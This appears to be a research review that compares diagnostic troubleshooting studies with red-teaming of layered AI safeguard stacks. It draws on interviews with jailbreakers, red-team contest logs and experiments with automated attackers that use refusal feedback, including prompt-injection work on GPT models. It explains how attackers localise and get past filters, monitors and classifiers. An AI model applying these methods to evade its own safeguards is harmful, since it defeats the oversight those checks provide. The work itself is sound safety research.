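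Research on doctors more directly challenges the idea that experts have a special method. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), compared physicians whom colleagues regarded as outstanding diagnosticians with others who had no such reputation. They found little difference in how the two groups reasoned, though they had expected the outstanding diagnosticians to reason better. Both groups formed a few hypotheses very early and then gathered information to check them. Performance on one case also poorly predicted performance on the next. Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical Problem-Solving by Medical Students*, found that new students and practicing doctors used much the same process, but that hypotheses improved with training.

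So doctors seem to improve largely by knowing more about diseases. Jonassen and Hung review medical research on how this knowledge changes with practice. Students begin with chains of cause and effect from biology. After seeing many patients, they rely on "illness scripts", remembered patterns that link a kind of patient and a set of symptoms to a disease. Experienced mechanics have something similar for particular makes and ages of car. On this account, an expert works through the system step by step less often than a competent beginner, because remembered cases usually provide the answer first.

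Lancaster and Kolodner partly disagreed. They acknowledged earlier evidence that diagnostic ability depends more on knowledge of the subject than on general skill, but they also saw differences in procedure among their students. These findings may be compatible, because the doctors in the medical studies had all learned to take a history and form hypotheses, so their methods varied little. A first-quarter mechanic has not yet learned a comparable routine. Differences in ability may therefore depend on method when only some people have learned one, and on knowledge once everyone has.

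Two differences between good and poor troubleshooters therefore look fairly robust. Good troubleshooters understand more accurately how the parts of the system affect one another, a difference found among programmers, mechanics and radar technicians. They also waste fewer steps, at least on problems of a recognizable type. The causal evidence is much more limited, but the navy training results suggest that people can learn some of this in a short course, without years of experience. The experts' speed is less robust, since much of it comes from recognizing faults they have met before. The same is true of their habit of checking the most likely cause first, which helps when past faults predict the next one but hinders them otherwise.

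Much of what people admire in experts is that they remember a lot and have a good sense of what to try first, which complicates the comparison between diagnosis and technique-cycling. A red-teamer with the same strengths might try known techniques in a well-chosen order and succeed early without explaining any failures. An observer would rightly see this as expertise, but it would not be evidence for the value of diagnosis.

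### Why safeguards are different from broken machines

Unlike a blown fuse, a classifier that blocks a request for a nerve agent recipe is working, and the red-teamer's aim is to find a harmful request that it doesn't block. Vessey notes that programmers distinguish testing, which reveals that a program contains an error, from debugging, which locates and corrects an error that testing has revealed. Red-teaming is mostly testing. Every troubleshooter in these studies knew that a fault existed, because the lamp was dark or the printout was wrong. A red-teamer may be searching for a hole that doesn't exist, and no experiment on repair can show when to stop looking.

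The comparison also fails at the step topographic search depends on, where the technician compares a reading with what a healthy system would show. For a tester trying to get past a stack of defenses, a block is the healthy reading, so there is no point in the system where readings change from good to bad, at least until a harmful request has got past a defense. The tester may learn how far a harmful request travelled before a defense stopped it, which is valuable, but only if the system reveals it.

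The troubleshooting studies measure skill at locating a fault, which is most of a repair job but may be a small part of an attack. A mechanic who has identified a bad relay can buy a new one and is nearly finished, but a red-teamer who has identified the output classifier as the obstacle still has to find something it will let through. The earlier figure of 60 attempts against three layers likewise assumed that localization took no attempts, so all 60 went on getting past the layers. *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, a later report from Risø, makes the related point that the features of diagnosis depend on whether the aim is to explain, compensate for, repair or punish. A developer who wants to fix a weakness after an attack needs to know much more about its cause than the attacker, who needed only a way around the obstacle.

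Nearly all these experiments also used one fault at a time. Vessey removed one line from each program, and each of Lancaster and Kolodner's cars had one failed part. Jonassen and Hung say that troubleshooting problems usually have a single fault and a clear sign of success, such as a car that starts once the part is replaced. A stack that blocks a request at several layers is more like the lamp with a dead bulb and a dead fuse. People trained on single faults might be especially prone to dismiss a change that solved half the problem, though none of these studies tested this.

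Vessey's programmers could read the whole program, the mechanics could open the hood, and the radar technicians could probe almost any wire. An outsider attacking a chatbot typically has only a text box and the refusals it returns. The studies are therefore a poor guide to ordinary attackers and a better guide to testers with inside information, such as the firms that received layer-level feedback from OpenAI. For those testers, the navy course suggests that a functional map of the system is useful and that people can learn to use one quickly. If electronics is any guide, a diagram of which layer receives what and what happens when a layer flags something would be more useful in training than a lecture on how neural networks learn.

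A red-teamer's situation can also change between attempts, whereas a broken car stays broken in the same way while the mechanic thinks. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on the next try, a developer can suspend an account that sends too many suspicious requests, and the safeguards may change from one week to the next. Control-room work is a closer match than repair because a plant keeps changing while its operators try to understand it from indirect signs. Rasmussen and Lind's operators did not always look for the root cause first. In Rasmussen and Lind's account, the sensible order is to judge the consequences, then see whether rearranging the equipment would get around the problem, and then look for the cause.

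Expert fixation may be the finding that carries over most readily to red-teaming, because it depends on the troubleshooter's memory and very little on the machine. A red-teamer's experience comes from earlier models and safeguards. When a developer replaces a classifier or adds a probe, a familiar-looking refusal may have an unfamiliar cause, the same situation that misled the experts in Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo's experiment. If fixation does carry over, a team of only veterans could all miss the same cause, and a newcomer might find it. This inference comes from studies of circuits and control rooms and would need testing on red-teamers.

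Troubleshooting research applies most directly to the people who build the safeguards, whose job resembles that of the technicians Rasmussen and Jensen studied. When a stack refuses a harmless question about protein, or lets through a request it should have stopped, there is a real fault to find. The developer knows what the right result would have been, can inspect every layer's verdict, can replay the request as often as necessary, and has to repair the fault.

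## Interviews and observation of people who attack systems

Companies sometimes build several defenses into a program that runs on the customer's own device, such as a video player that enforces copy protection. Some defenses scramble the code to make it hard to read, while others detect tampering or block debuggers, which let a person pause a running program and look inside. Someone attacking such a program is in much the same position as a red-teamer facing a safeguard stack.

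### Professionals against protected programs

Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017), in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*, studied attacks on a protected media player, software license manager and one-time password system. The companies that made these programs asked professional security testers, some in-house and some from outside firms, to break the protections. Their longer account, *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*, adds that each program combined three to six kinds of protection, and that each team worked on its program full-time for 30 days before writing a report. Seven researchers independently labeled the passages that described how the attackers worked, producing 459 annotations, and then met to build a shared model from them.

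Diagnosis is central to the model. Attackers study the program and use what they know about common protections to form a hypothesis about what they are facing. The clue often comes from a failed attempt. One team reported that a debugger could not attach because something was already attached to the program, and a researcher labeled the passage as a guess about a protection that keeps debuggers out. To check their guesses, attackers ran further analyses or looked for familiar patterns. In one case they studied a simpler program with a similar protection. This could not break the real program, but it let them examine the suspected protection by itself.

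The attackers also kept estimating how much effort each approach would take, and they dropped those that seemed to need too much, even if they would probably have worked. Removing a protection was usually hard, so they preferred to get around it. They had to identify the protection first (localization), but they often didn't need to understand it fully.

Nobody knows how often the teams identified a protection before choosing an approach and how often they guessed. Ceccato and colleagues asked the teams what proportion of their time they spent on each activity, but none of them reported it. Annotation counts don't measure this reliably because they depend heavily on how much a team wrote. The media player report received 279 annotations and the license manager report 82. The project does show that teams both identified protections and guessed. Attackers speculated about protections "even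 when they have not much evidence about them" and then took the approach that seemed easiest based on that speculation.

The same researchers also ran a public contest with eight small protected programs and a prize of €200 for the first person to break each one. One amateur broke five, and the researchers interviewed him by email. Like the professionals, he guessed at protections and looked for the easiest path. But only the professionals' reports contained passages about confirming a hypothesis or explaining why an attack had failed.

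The comparison is too uneven to show that professionals diagnose more. The interview covered only the five programs the amateur had broken, so there was less failure to explain. Those programs had between 94 and 164 lines of source code before the researchers added protections, while the smallest professional target had 6,487. All eight programs had also gone through the same protection software, and the amateur noticed the similarity and reused what had worked before. This is good practice, and it takes much less diagnosis than starting afresh.

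The five programs he broke ran entirely on the attacker's machine. The three that nobody broke all relied on a remote server for part of their protection. One of these checked its key one character at a time and moved on only if the last character was right. In principle this is the same defect as the clicking dials on Simon's safe, but no one exploited it. One contest is weak evidence, especially as the winner mentioned trouble with a networking library that he blamed on his own device. Still, a commercial chatbot is more like the three unbroken programs, since an outsider never holds a copy of the model or its classifiers. Professionals who can take a program apart may diagnose well partly because they can inspect so much of it.

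Ceccato and colleagues observe that attackers normally accept what their tools report and build on it, so a tool that misrepresents the program can send them down a useless path for some time before they question it. The researchers recommend that designers of protections exploit this. A safeguard stack that returned misleading refusals might waste a diagnosing attacker's time in the same way, but it would hardly affect someone relying on brute force.

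*Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of security professionals, criticizes earlier research on protected software for staying at a high conceptual level and not analyzing how hackers find and choose vulnerabilities. The criticism seems fair. A model with an arrow from "failure" to "hypothesis" shows that attackers sometimes reason this way, but not whether their hypotheses were right.

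### Watching reverse engineers at work

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) reports on 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code. Most were looking for vulnerabilities, and the rest analyzed malware. Each chose an interesting program they had recently taken apart and repeated the steps with the same tools on a shared screen, while an interviewer asked about their decisions. The researchers wanted a demonstration because experts do many things automatically and leave them out when they describe their work from memory.

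The participants began with a broad overview of the program, then scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran small experiments to answer specific questions. After seeing the results, they went back to scanning with better questions. All 16 formed hypotheses about what the program did, and 13 tested hypotheses by running it under chosen conditions.

These figures suggest that nearly all experienced people test hypotheses, but most of the hypotheses were about how a program worked, not why an attempt had failed. Only one of the 16 participants described checking at the start which security defenses the program had. He did it because he had "been burned in the past" by long searches that an early check would have prevented. The true number may be higher, since Votipka and colleagues warn that participants may have left things out of their accounts. They ran no statistical comparisons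 for that reason.

Experience guided most choices about where to look. Fourteen participants relied on it first and, when it didn't help, used simple rules such as starting with the largest section of code. The same researchers had earlier interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers (people who look for vulnerabilities to get them fixed) and found that experts at discovering vulnerabilities depend heavily on prior experience. Firefighters seem to decide similarly, by recognizing a situation and acting on what worked last time, and research suggests the same of mechanics and doctors.

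One participant combined diagnosis with brute force. He used software to feed large numbers of altered inputs to a program, but only once he had "a good feel for the inputs" and knew which part to target. In the earlier three-layer example, solving one layer and keeping it solved cuts the blind search from 8,000 attempts to 400. A little diagnosis can therefore make brute force practical, and an evaluation that treats them as alternatives may miss how a competent attacker would use them.

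### Language models and the "alchemist mindset"

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) was the first large interview study of people who attack language models. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included security professionals, researchers, artists and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. The study used grounded theory, in which researchers label interview passages and build categories from them without starting from a hypothesis.

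The interviewees described their work differently from Ceccato's professionals. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Another compared the work to alchemy and said that people were "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks". He thought this attitude kept him honest by discouraging him from believing his own theories about the models. Inie and colleagues named an "alchemist mindset" as one of five defining features of the activity. They found that people's approaches were rarely systematic enough to count as strategy in the military sense, but they could still sort them into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

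Ideas spread quickly. One interviewee said the core of the community was about a dozen people on Twitter, who riffed on each other's discoveries in group chats. Professionals used the same ideas. A member of one company's red team described starting with a framework from academic research, then going back to "square one" and assembling a new set of tools the way Twitter users had been doing for months.

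A technique can spread this way without anyone knowing why it works. This becomes a problem when the technique stops working, which happened often because developers kept updating the models. The study did not test this, but someone who understood why a technique had worked would be better able to repair it than someone who had only copied it and would have to wait for the next one.

Most interviewees had no organized way of recording their prompts or the results, and many thought they should have one. They kept scattered notes, and much of the community's knowledge existed as screenshots. Screenshots usually preserve successes, but diagnosis also requires records of failures, because an attempt that nearly worked and one that made no progress can indicate different barriers.

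The attackers were under little time pressure. Apart from the professional red-teamers, most estimated spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, mainly for fun or out of curiosity. With so little at stake, they had little reason to design careful tests.

Simple targets may also explain the lack of theory. These people were attacking early chatbots, which probably had fewer and weaker defenses than the stacks of 2026, and working out which layer blocked an attack doesn't shorten the search when there is only one layer. Trial and error may have been the right method at the time. It also seems to have worked for people without special skills. Inie and colleagues summarize a user study with 92 participants in which people with no computing background could jailbreak models, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

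### Red-teaming as a job

By 2025 red-teaming had become an ordinary job. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did, including content moderators and product managers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. Experiments on expert troubleshooters may therefore be a poor guide to what a typical company team can do.

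Ren and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses they found to organizational resistance and inertia, and recommend red-teaming throughout development. They also cite research by Ali and colleagues on wider responsible-AI work, which found that pressure to launch products pushes ethical concerns aside and that reorganizations break up teams and destroy institutional memory. Either problem could plausibly suppress diagnosis. A tester with two days before a launch will probably run the known techniques and report the results. A team that loses its members also loses their explanations of past failures, which people rarely write down.

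Some red-teamers never attack a live system in the way this comparison assumes. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who create, reuse or evaluate sets of adversarial prompts. Some built their sets from scratch, some repurposed existing ones, and some drew on people's conversations with models. Their professional background influenced whether they saw red-teaming as exploration or as a classification task.

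Giving every model the same fixed set of prompts makes comparison easy. But a tester can't adapt the prompts after a refusal, so running through them is technique-cycling by design, however carefully each one was written. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that risks arise over several turns of conversation, and that practitioners used to benchmarks had not expected red-teaming to be so interactive. A test made of single prompts would miss those risks and prevent the tester from following up on a failure.

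### What people cannot tell an interviewer

All of these studies rely on people's accounts of their own thinking, which can make that thinking seem more orderly than it was. A tester might try thirty things without success, find that the thirty-first works, and only then think of a reason. A month later, they may sincerely remember having had the reason first. Researchers' questions can encourage this. Ceccato's team had the professionals fill in a report template with their assumptions, their strategy and how they adjusted it when it failed. The team also asked the contest winner how he "knew" that a particular protection was present, a wording that makes it awkward to answer that he didn't.

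Interviewees can also understate how carefully they reason. Some of Inie's may have done so, since their community enjoyed calling prompts "spells" and models "demons". The contrast between methodical software hackers and language-model alchemists could therefore come partly from comparing a professional report with a chat about a hobby.

Demonstrations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Votipka's participants had originally spent from several hours to weeks on their programs, and the interviews lasted 70 minutes on average. The interviewers encouraged participants to include steps that had led nowhere, but nobody can repeat weeks of wrong turns in about an hour, and the participants already knew how their work had turned out.

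A more basic gap is that researchers rarely interview people who failed. The contest interview was with the winner, Inie's team sought out the most prominent jailbreakers, and Votipka's team accepted only people with at least three years of experience who rated their own skill at three or more out of five. Even if nine out of ten successful attackers say they worked from hypotheses, that does not explain who succeeds if nine out of ten unsuccessful attackers would say the same. Elstein found roughly this pattern when comparing outstanding and ordinary diagnosticians.

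Logs of attacks avoid the problem of memory, but they don't show the attackers' reasons. *Understanding Hackers' Work* points out that research matching recorded attacks to a standard catalog of hacking techniques can establish which techniques the attackers used, but not why they chose them.

For a better record, testers would write down before each attempt which layer they think stopped the last one, what they expect to happen next, and what result would change their mind. The system would time-stamp each entry and keep every attempt, including those by testers who never succeed. Afterwards, the developer could compare each explanation with the layer that actually blocked the attempt.

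Testers' accuracy on these entries should be compared with the accuracy they would get by always naming the layer that blocks most often. If the input classifier is responsible for 70 percent of blocks, a tester who writes "input classifier" every time will be right 70 percent of the time without diagnosing anything. Good localization means beating that figure, rather than the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four layers. The entries would also show whether testers act on their explanations. A red-teamer, like Vessey's programmers, might name a suspect and then try the next technique on the list anyway.

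Companies might accept such a log more readily than a camera. The security firms in Ceccato's study refused video and screen recording and agreed only to a written report. The main drawback is that writing down an explanation may cause people to form one, so the log could create the behavior it is meant to measure. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a randomly chosen half of the testers to keep a log and comparing their success with that of the other half.

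## Records from red-teaming competitions and platforms

Red-teaming competitions and practice sites provide some of the information that interviews miss, because their servers store every attempt, including those by people who gave up. Researchers can learn from the logs who succeeded and how many tries it took, but not what anyone was thinking.

### Automated and manual attacks

Crucible is a practice site where users attack AI systems, usually to extract hidden text. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of its language-model challenges. Users could type into a chat window or send prompts from a program.

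Only 1.97 percent of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49 percent of the challenges they started. They solved 69.5 percent when they used automation and 47.6 percent when they worked entirely by hand. These solve rates are shares of user-challenge pairs, each covering one person's whole effort on one challenge. The paper also reports that 5.2 percent of users automated, but this figure matches the share of pairs that involved automation (347 of 6,627), so the share of users may be different.

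Mulla and colleagues inferred automation from users' sessions, without asking the users themselves. They defined a session as a run of attempts with gaps of no more than five minutes. They first labeled a session automated if it had over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had 10 or fewer. They then trained a classifier on features such as the number and timing of requests, and had two language models judge the sessions it flagged. A session counted as automated if either model flagged it. The published counts don't quite fit this rule, since one model alone flagged 881 sessions but the final total is 868. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labeled some manual sessions as automated.

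This method put a whole pair in the automated group if even one session looked automated, so the label partly reflects persistence. Someone who kept going for days had many chances to produce such a session, while someone who tried three prompts and left was counted as a manual failure.

Automated sessions also contained far more attempts. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. The first figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the entire dataset. If the manual figure is right, the automated average was about 72. That is still nine times as many, and more attempts alone can greatly increase the chance of success. Someone with a 1 percent chance on each attempt will succeed at least once about 8 percent of the time in 8 attempts and 52 percent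 of the time in 72.

On the same assumption, manual users solved roughly one challenge for every 50 attempts, and automated users one for every 260. An equal-budget comparison might therefore favor the manual users. That comparison might also mislead, because people spend the most attempts on the hardest challenges, and a few users can dominate the totals. One person made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of all attempts in the dataset.

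Users chose whether to automate. Those who did could program and probably cared more about winning, so they might have done better by hand too. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its advantage didn't come only from users picking easier ones, though often only a handful of users automated a given challenge. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated execution, but users who mixed the two on a challenge solved it 63.1 percent of the time, against 76.9 percent for those who only automated. Self-selection may explain this too, because people who are stuck have the most reason to change methods.

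When manual solvers succeeded, they were often much faster than those who used automation. Mulla and colleagues report that they were 5.2 times faster, but the median times in the paper, 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones, imply a factor of nearly eight. They point out that few people write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so the quick solutions end up in the manual group.

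Even a well-controlled comparison of automated and manual attackers wouldn't compare brute force with diagnosis. Many of the automated attackers adjusted their prompts in response to the replies, and a person typing by hand can work through a list of prompts without thinking about why any of them failed.

### A few players and many near-copies

In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest to make AI agents break their rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The average was about 31 successes per person, but the top ten players had 8,955 between them, according to results published by Gray Swan (2025). About 0.5 percent of the participants therefore produced 14 percent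 of the successes.

The top five players tied at 924. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably beaten every combination of model and scenario open to them. The leaderboard therefore can't show which of the five was best at finding weaknesses, and the organizers ranked them by speed.

Successes were also concentrated in a later contest on the same platform, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Anthropic's contest against its Constitutional Classifiers had 339 participants, and only four teams earned a payout, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

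One good idea can produce many successes, so a high count doesn't by itself show that a player is far more skilled than the rest. A player who finds a template that works almost everywhere can paste it into one scenario after another, changing a few words each time. In the 2025 contest, a perfect template would have produced 924 successes. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of nearly identical winning attacks. The largest group had 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five main groups each came from a single person.

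Those four people may have diagnosed a weakness that many models shared, or they may have tried a familiar idea and been lucky. They may also have learned it from someone else. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have converged on similar templates because they knew the same techniques. The organizers removed exact duplicates only within the same combination of model and scenario, so the same text counted again when a player used it on a different model.

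Prizes encourage players to repeat attacks that work rather than diagnose the ones that fail. The 2025 contest paid for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break something. Under Gray Swan's rules, the first 50 newcomers to succeed won $100 each, and the ten players with the most successes got fast-tracked job interviews. A player who spends an afternoon working out why one attack failed may learn a lot, but will fall behind someone who spends it reusing a successful one. If careful diagnosis is rare in such a contest, the reason may simply be that the prizes didn't reward it.

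In the later contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the success rate stayed roughly flat. We might expect the rate to rise if players were steadily learning how the models failed. But it could stay flat despite that learning if players had already used up the easy scenarios, or if newcomers kept replacing experienced players.

### What players were attacking

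Most of these records come from attacks on single models, where the question of which layer blocked an attack doesn't arise. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, describes a classroom exercise of this kind. In Rome, 48 master's students each had two hours to attack one small Italian-English model, and they succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) is the main exception. It studies a public game in which players tried to get a password out of a chatbot. After two easy levels, players faced three defenses separately, in random order: a filter that looked for certain words, a second language model that checked the exchange, and a long set of instructions telling the chatbot to keep the password secret. The last level combined all three.

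| Source | Target | What players could see |
|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Mostly single models, some connected to tools or databases | The system's replies |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Single models with simulated tools | The agent's replies and quick verdicts on success |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single models acting as agents | The agent's replies, and a verdict on request |
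| Giarrusso and colleagues | One small model | The model's replies |
| Pfister and colleagues | One defense at a time, then a stack of three | A hint about the defenses, then a reply or refusal |

Diagnosis can still help against a single model, since a tester may want to know which part of a request led to the refusal. Some Crucible challenges also have stages, and many of them require players to chain several types of attack, according to *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark built from the site's challenges.

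Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in late 2024. They randomly assigned the chatbot's model, its task and the order of the three middle levels, so players couldn't choose the defenses that suited them. They assumed that attackers adapt and analyzed sessions, each a series of prompts in which a reply can influence the next prompt. Their main calculations don't measure this adaptation. They use only the number of prompts in each session and whether the player won, which can't distinguish careful reasoning from lucky guessing.

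Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9 to 6.4 percent of players beat the combined level, depending on the chatbot's task, although everyone who reached it had already beaten each defense separately. These figures probably overstate the strength of the combined defenses, because they are percentages of everyone who finished the middle levels, and many of those people seem to have stopped there. For sessions in which people played the combined level, the paper's failure rates imply success rates between 0 and 42 percent, most of them near 20 percent.

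The game also allows a rough check on the earlier arithmetic of adding and multiplying. With GPT-3.5 as a general chatbot, winners needed an average of 21 prompts against the word filter, 4 against the checking model and 28 against the long instructions. The sum is about 54 and the product about 2,600. Winners at the combined level needed 42 prompts. With GPT-4, the sum is 64, the product is about 7,700, and winners needed 87.

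This is what one would see if players solved the layers one at a time, but there are at least three other explanations. First, the averages include only winners, so they leave out players who would have needed 2,600 prompts and gave up long before then. Second, winners already had prompts that had worked on the separate levels. Third, the layers overlapped. Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt from each session on the middle levels, leaving out those that even a weak defense stopped, and about 13 percent drew no detectable refusal from any of the three defenses. A player with enough prompts like these wouldn't need to tell the layers apart.

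Players knew which defenses the last level contained because the game had introduced each one and then announced that it was combining them. If Pfister and colleagues had also told a random half of the players which defense blocked each attempt, they could have directly measured how much that information helped.

Most winners were blocked several times before they succeeded. Pfister and colleagues replayed winning sessions in which none of the defenses caught the final prompt, and found that a rule ending a session after three blocks would have stopped 75 percent of them. The players in those sessions could have learned from the blocks, but players who ignored them would leave the same kind of record. The rule would also lock out some honest users, since the combined defenses refused 26 to 42 percent of a set of harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

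### Ten attempts with two explanations

Giarrusso and colleagues labeled every conversation with the techniques it contained. The success rates of the seven main families of technique ranged only from 9 to 17 percent, so the order in which a student tried them may not have mattered much. The labels don't record why a student chose each next technique. In the invented contest log below, each letter stands for a known technique.

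| Attempt | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Blocked |
| 2 | B | Blocked |
| 3 | C | Vague answer |
| 4 | C again | Vague answer |
| 5 | C with A | Blocked |
| 6 | C with B | Vague answer |
| 7 | C with D | Blocked |
| 8 | C with E | Vague answer |
| 9 | C with F | Blocked |
| 10 | C with G | Harmful answer |

One tester could have produced this log by diagnosis. After the vague answer at attempt 3, she suspects two obstacles, a filter that C gets past and a model that is still reluctant to help. She repeats C to check that the result wasn't chance. She then keeps C and looks for an addition that changes the model's behavior without setting off the filter again, and she finds one at attempt 10.

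Another tester could have produced the same log by working down a list of techniques from A to G. C does better than A or B, so he tries it once more, then adds each of the others in alphabetical order. He doesn't know how many layers there are, and he succeeds with G only because he eventually reaches it on the list.

G may not even have mattered. If every attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, whatever the technique, 40 percent of testers would succeed within ten attempts. Each of their logs would end with a success, and the last change would look like the reason for it. This is a risk with language models. When Dziemian and colleagues resubmitted a sample of winning attacks to the same models, many didn't work reliably.

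Repeating an attack can at least test whether its success was luck. If C with G succeeds in 15 of 20 further attempts and C alone in none, G matters. But both testers would pass this check, because both found a combination that works. The difference between them might appear only after the developer replaced the filter. If the first tester's theory was right, she would then know to keep G and look for a substitute for C.

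## Controlled tests of automated attackers

A program, unlike a person, can attack the same target twice with no memory of the first attempt. Researchers can therefore give one attacker feedback on its failures, make another start fresh each time, and compare them on the same requests with the same number of tries. Teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both run this comparison and got opposite results.

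The question matters more as developers automate red-teaming. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anthropic's Anvil, which uses Claude to search for jailbreaks in the company's own models and design better safeguards.

### Ten turns against ten fresh starts

The Google DeepMind experiment appears in an appendix to the paper on Gemini's probes. Kramár and colleagues randomly picked 100 harmful cybersecurity requests from a test set and had an attacker language model try to get each one answered. The attacker had to get past two layers of defense, a monitor that judged the prompt and the target model's own refusals. The team ran the attacker 20 times on each request, with up to ten turns per run, for a maximum of 20,000 attempts.

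After each turn, the attacker received its earlier prompts and two verdicts: whether the prompt had got past the monitor, and whether the target model had complied. The verdicts came without explanations, but they were still a form of layer-level feedback.

An attacker that rewrites a request can also get it past the monitor by making it harmless. The team therefore counted an attempt as a success only if it got past the monitor and drew a reply at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training had given to the original request. An automated judge compared the two replies.

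Kramár and colleagues calculated an equal-budget baseline from the first turns, when the attacker had no feedback yet. If M of N first turns on a request succeeded, the estimated chance that at least one of T independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ.

M/N estimates the chance that one try works, so 1 − M/N is the chance that it fails, and (1 − M/N)^T is the chance that all T tries fail.

If a single try has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent tries have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An attacker that learned from its failures and succeeded within ten turns 80 percent of the time would have four times the success rate of a single try, but would do worse than ten independent tries.

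The 89 percent figure is correct only if every request is equally hard. If half the requests had a 40 percent chance of success per try and the other half had none, the average success rate for one try would still be 20 percent, but ten tries would succeed on only about 50 percent of requests. Applying the formula to the overall average would therefore overstate the baseline that the adaptive attacker has to beat. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by calculating the baseline for each request separately and adding up the results.

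Repetition succeeded more often than revision at every limit from two tries to ten. The two-try result is the most informative because both methods make the same first attempt and can differ only in what they do after it fails. The revised prompts must therefore have succeeded less often, on average, than fresh starts on the same requests. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because both methods were tried on each request.

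The method even slightly favors the adaptive attacker, because on average it underestimates the success of repetition. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success per try, 20 first attempts will usually all fail, and the formula then estimates that repetition has no chance of success. Averaged over all possible outcomes of those 20 attempts, its estimate of the chance of success in ten tries is about 8 percent, while the true figure is nearly 10 percent.

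One plausible explanation is that revisions stayed too close to prompts that had already failed, while a fresh start could try any approach. Kramár and colleagues had modeled their attacker on a published method that revises failed prompts. They note that their finding doesn't contradict the original paper, which never compared the method with repetition.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to generate and select better programs, rewrote the attacker's instructions and raised its success rate on a single try from 20 to 26 percent. If all requests were equally hard, that improvement would help about as much as a third of an extra try. Repetition still worked better than revision at every budget above one try.

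In another version, the attacker also received three attacks chosen at random from the successes and failures of other runs. Adaptation finally outperformed repetition, but by a negligible margin. The gain is surprisingly small, since the other runs presumably targeted the same request and one might expect an attacker to copy a success it had seen. The team judged that the gain didn't justify the extra complexity and computation.

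This is good evidence against assuming that feedback helps, but weaker evidence about strong stacks. Suppose two independent layers of equal strength together let through 20 percent of attempts, so each layer passes about 45 percent. By the earlier arithmetic, blind search needs 5 attempts on average and solving the layers separately needs about 4.5, so even an attacker that used the verdicts perfectly would have gained little.

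Harder requests leave more room to improve on blind tries. If each layer passed only 10 percent of attempts, ten blind tries would succeed about 10 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for an attacker that could solve the layers separately and keep its progress. *STACK* (2025) reports a much larger difference, with success rising from 0 to 71 percent on one benchmark when the attacker worked through a safeguard pipeline in stages.

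### An attacker that did gain from feedback

OpenAI's comparison comes from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system act against its user or developer. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) first tested a language model as the attacker, without training it specially for the task. The attacker had to write a message that made a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction.

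In one condition, the attacker made a number of independent attempts. In the other, it made the same number in sequence and could see the target's response to each one before making the next. The attacker succeeded if at least one attempt worked. More attempts helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its lead generally grew as the number increased.

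The clearest difference from the Gemini experiment is the feedback. The tool that Wallace and colleagues built can return the target's full response, assessments from judge models, and the probabilities that the target assigned to pieces of text. These probabilities can show that an attack almost worked. The Gemini attacker received two yes/no verdicts, so a near miss could look the same as a hopeless attempt. OpenAI's attacker could also write and run code to vary its attacks.

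But the experiments also used different attackers, targets and goals, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Small corrections may help more when persuading a model to ignore a formatting rule than when persuading it to help with a cyberattack. The safest conclusion is that feedback can work better than repetition in some settings and worse in others.

Wallace and colleagues then trained a specialist attacker, GPT-Red. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practiced against a varied group of defending models, earning a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. The training took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the corresponding stage of its recent production models.

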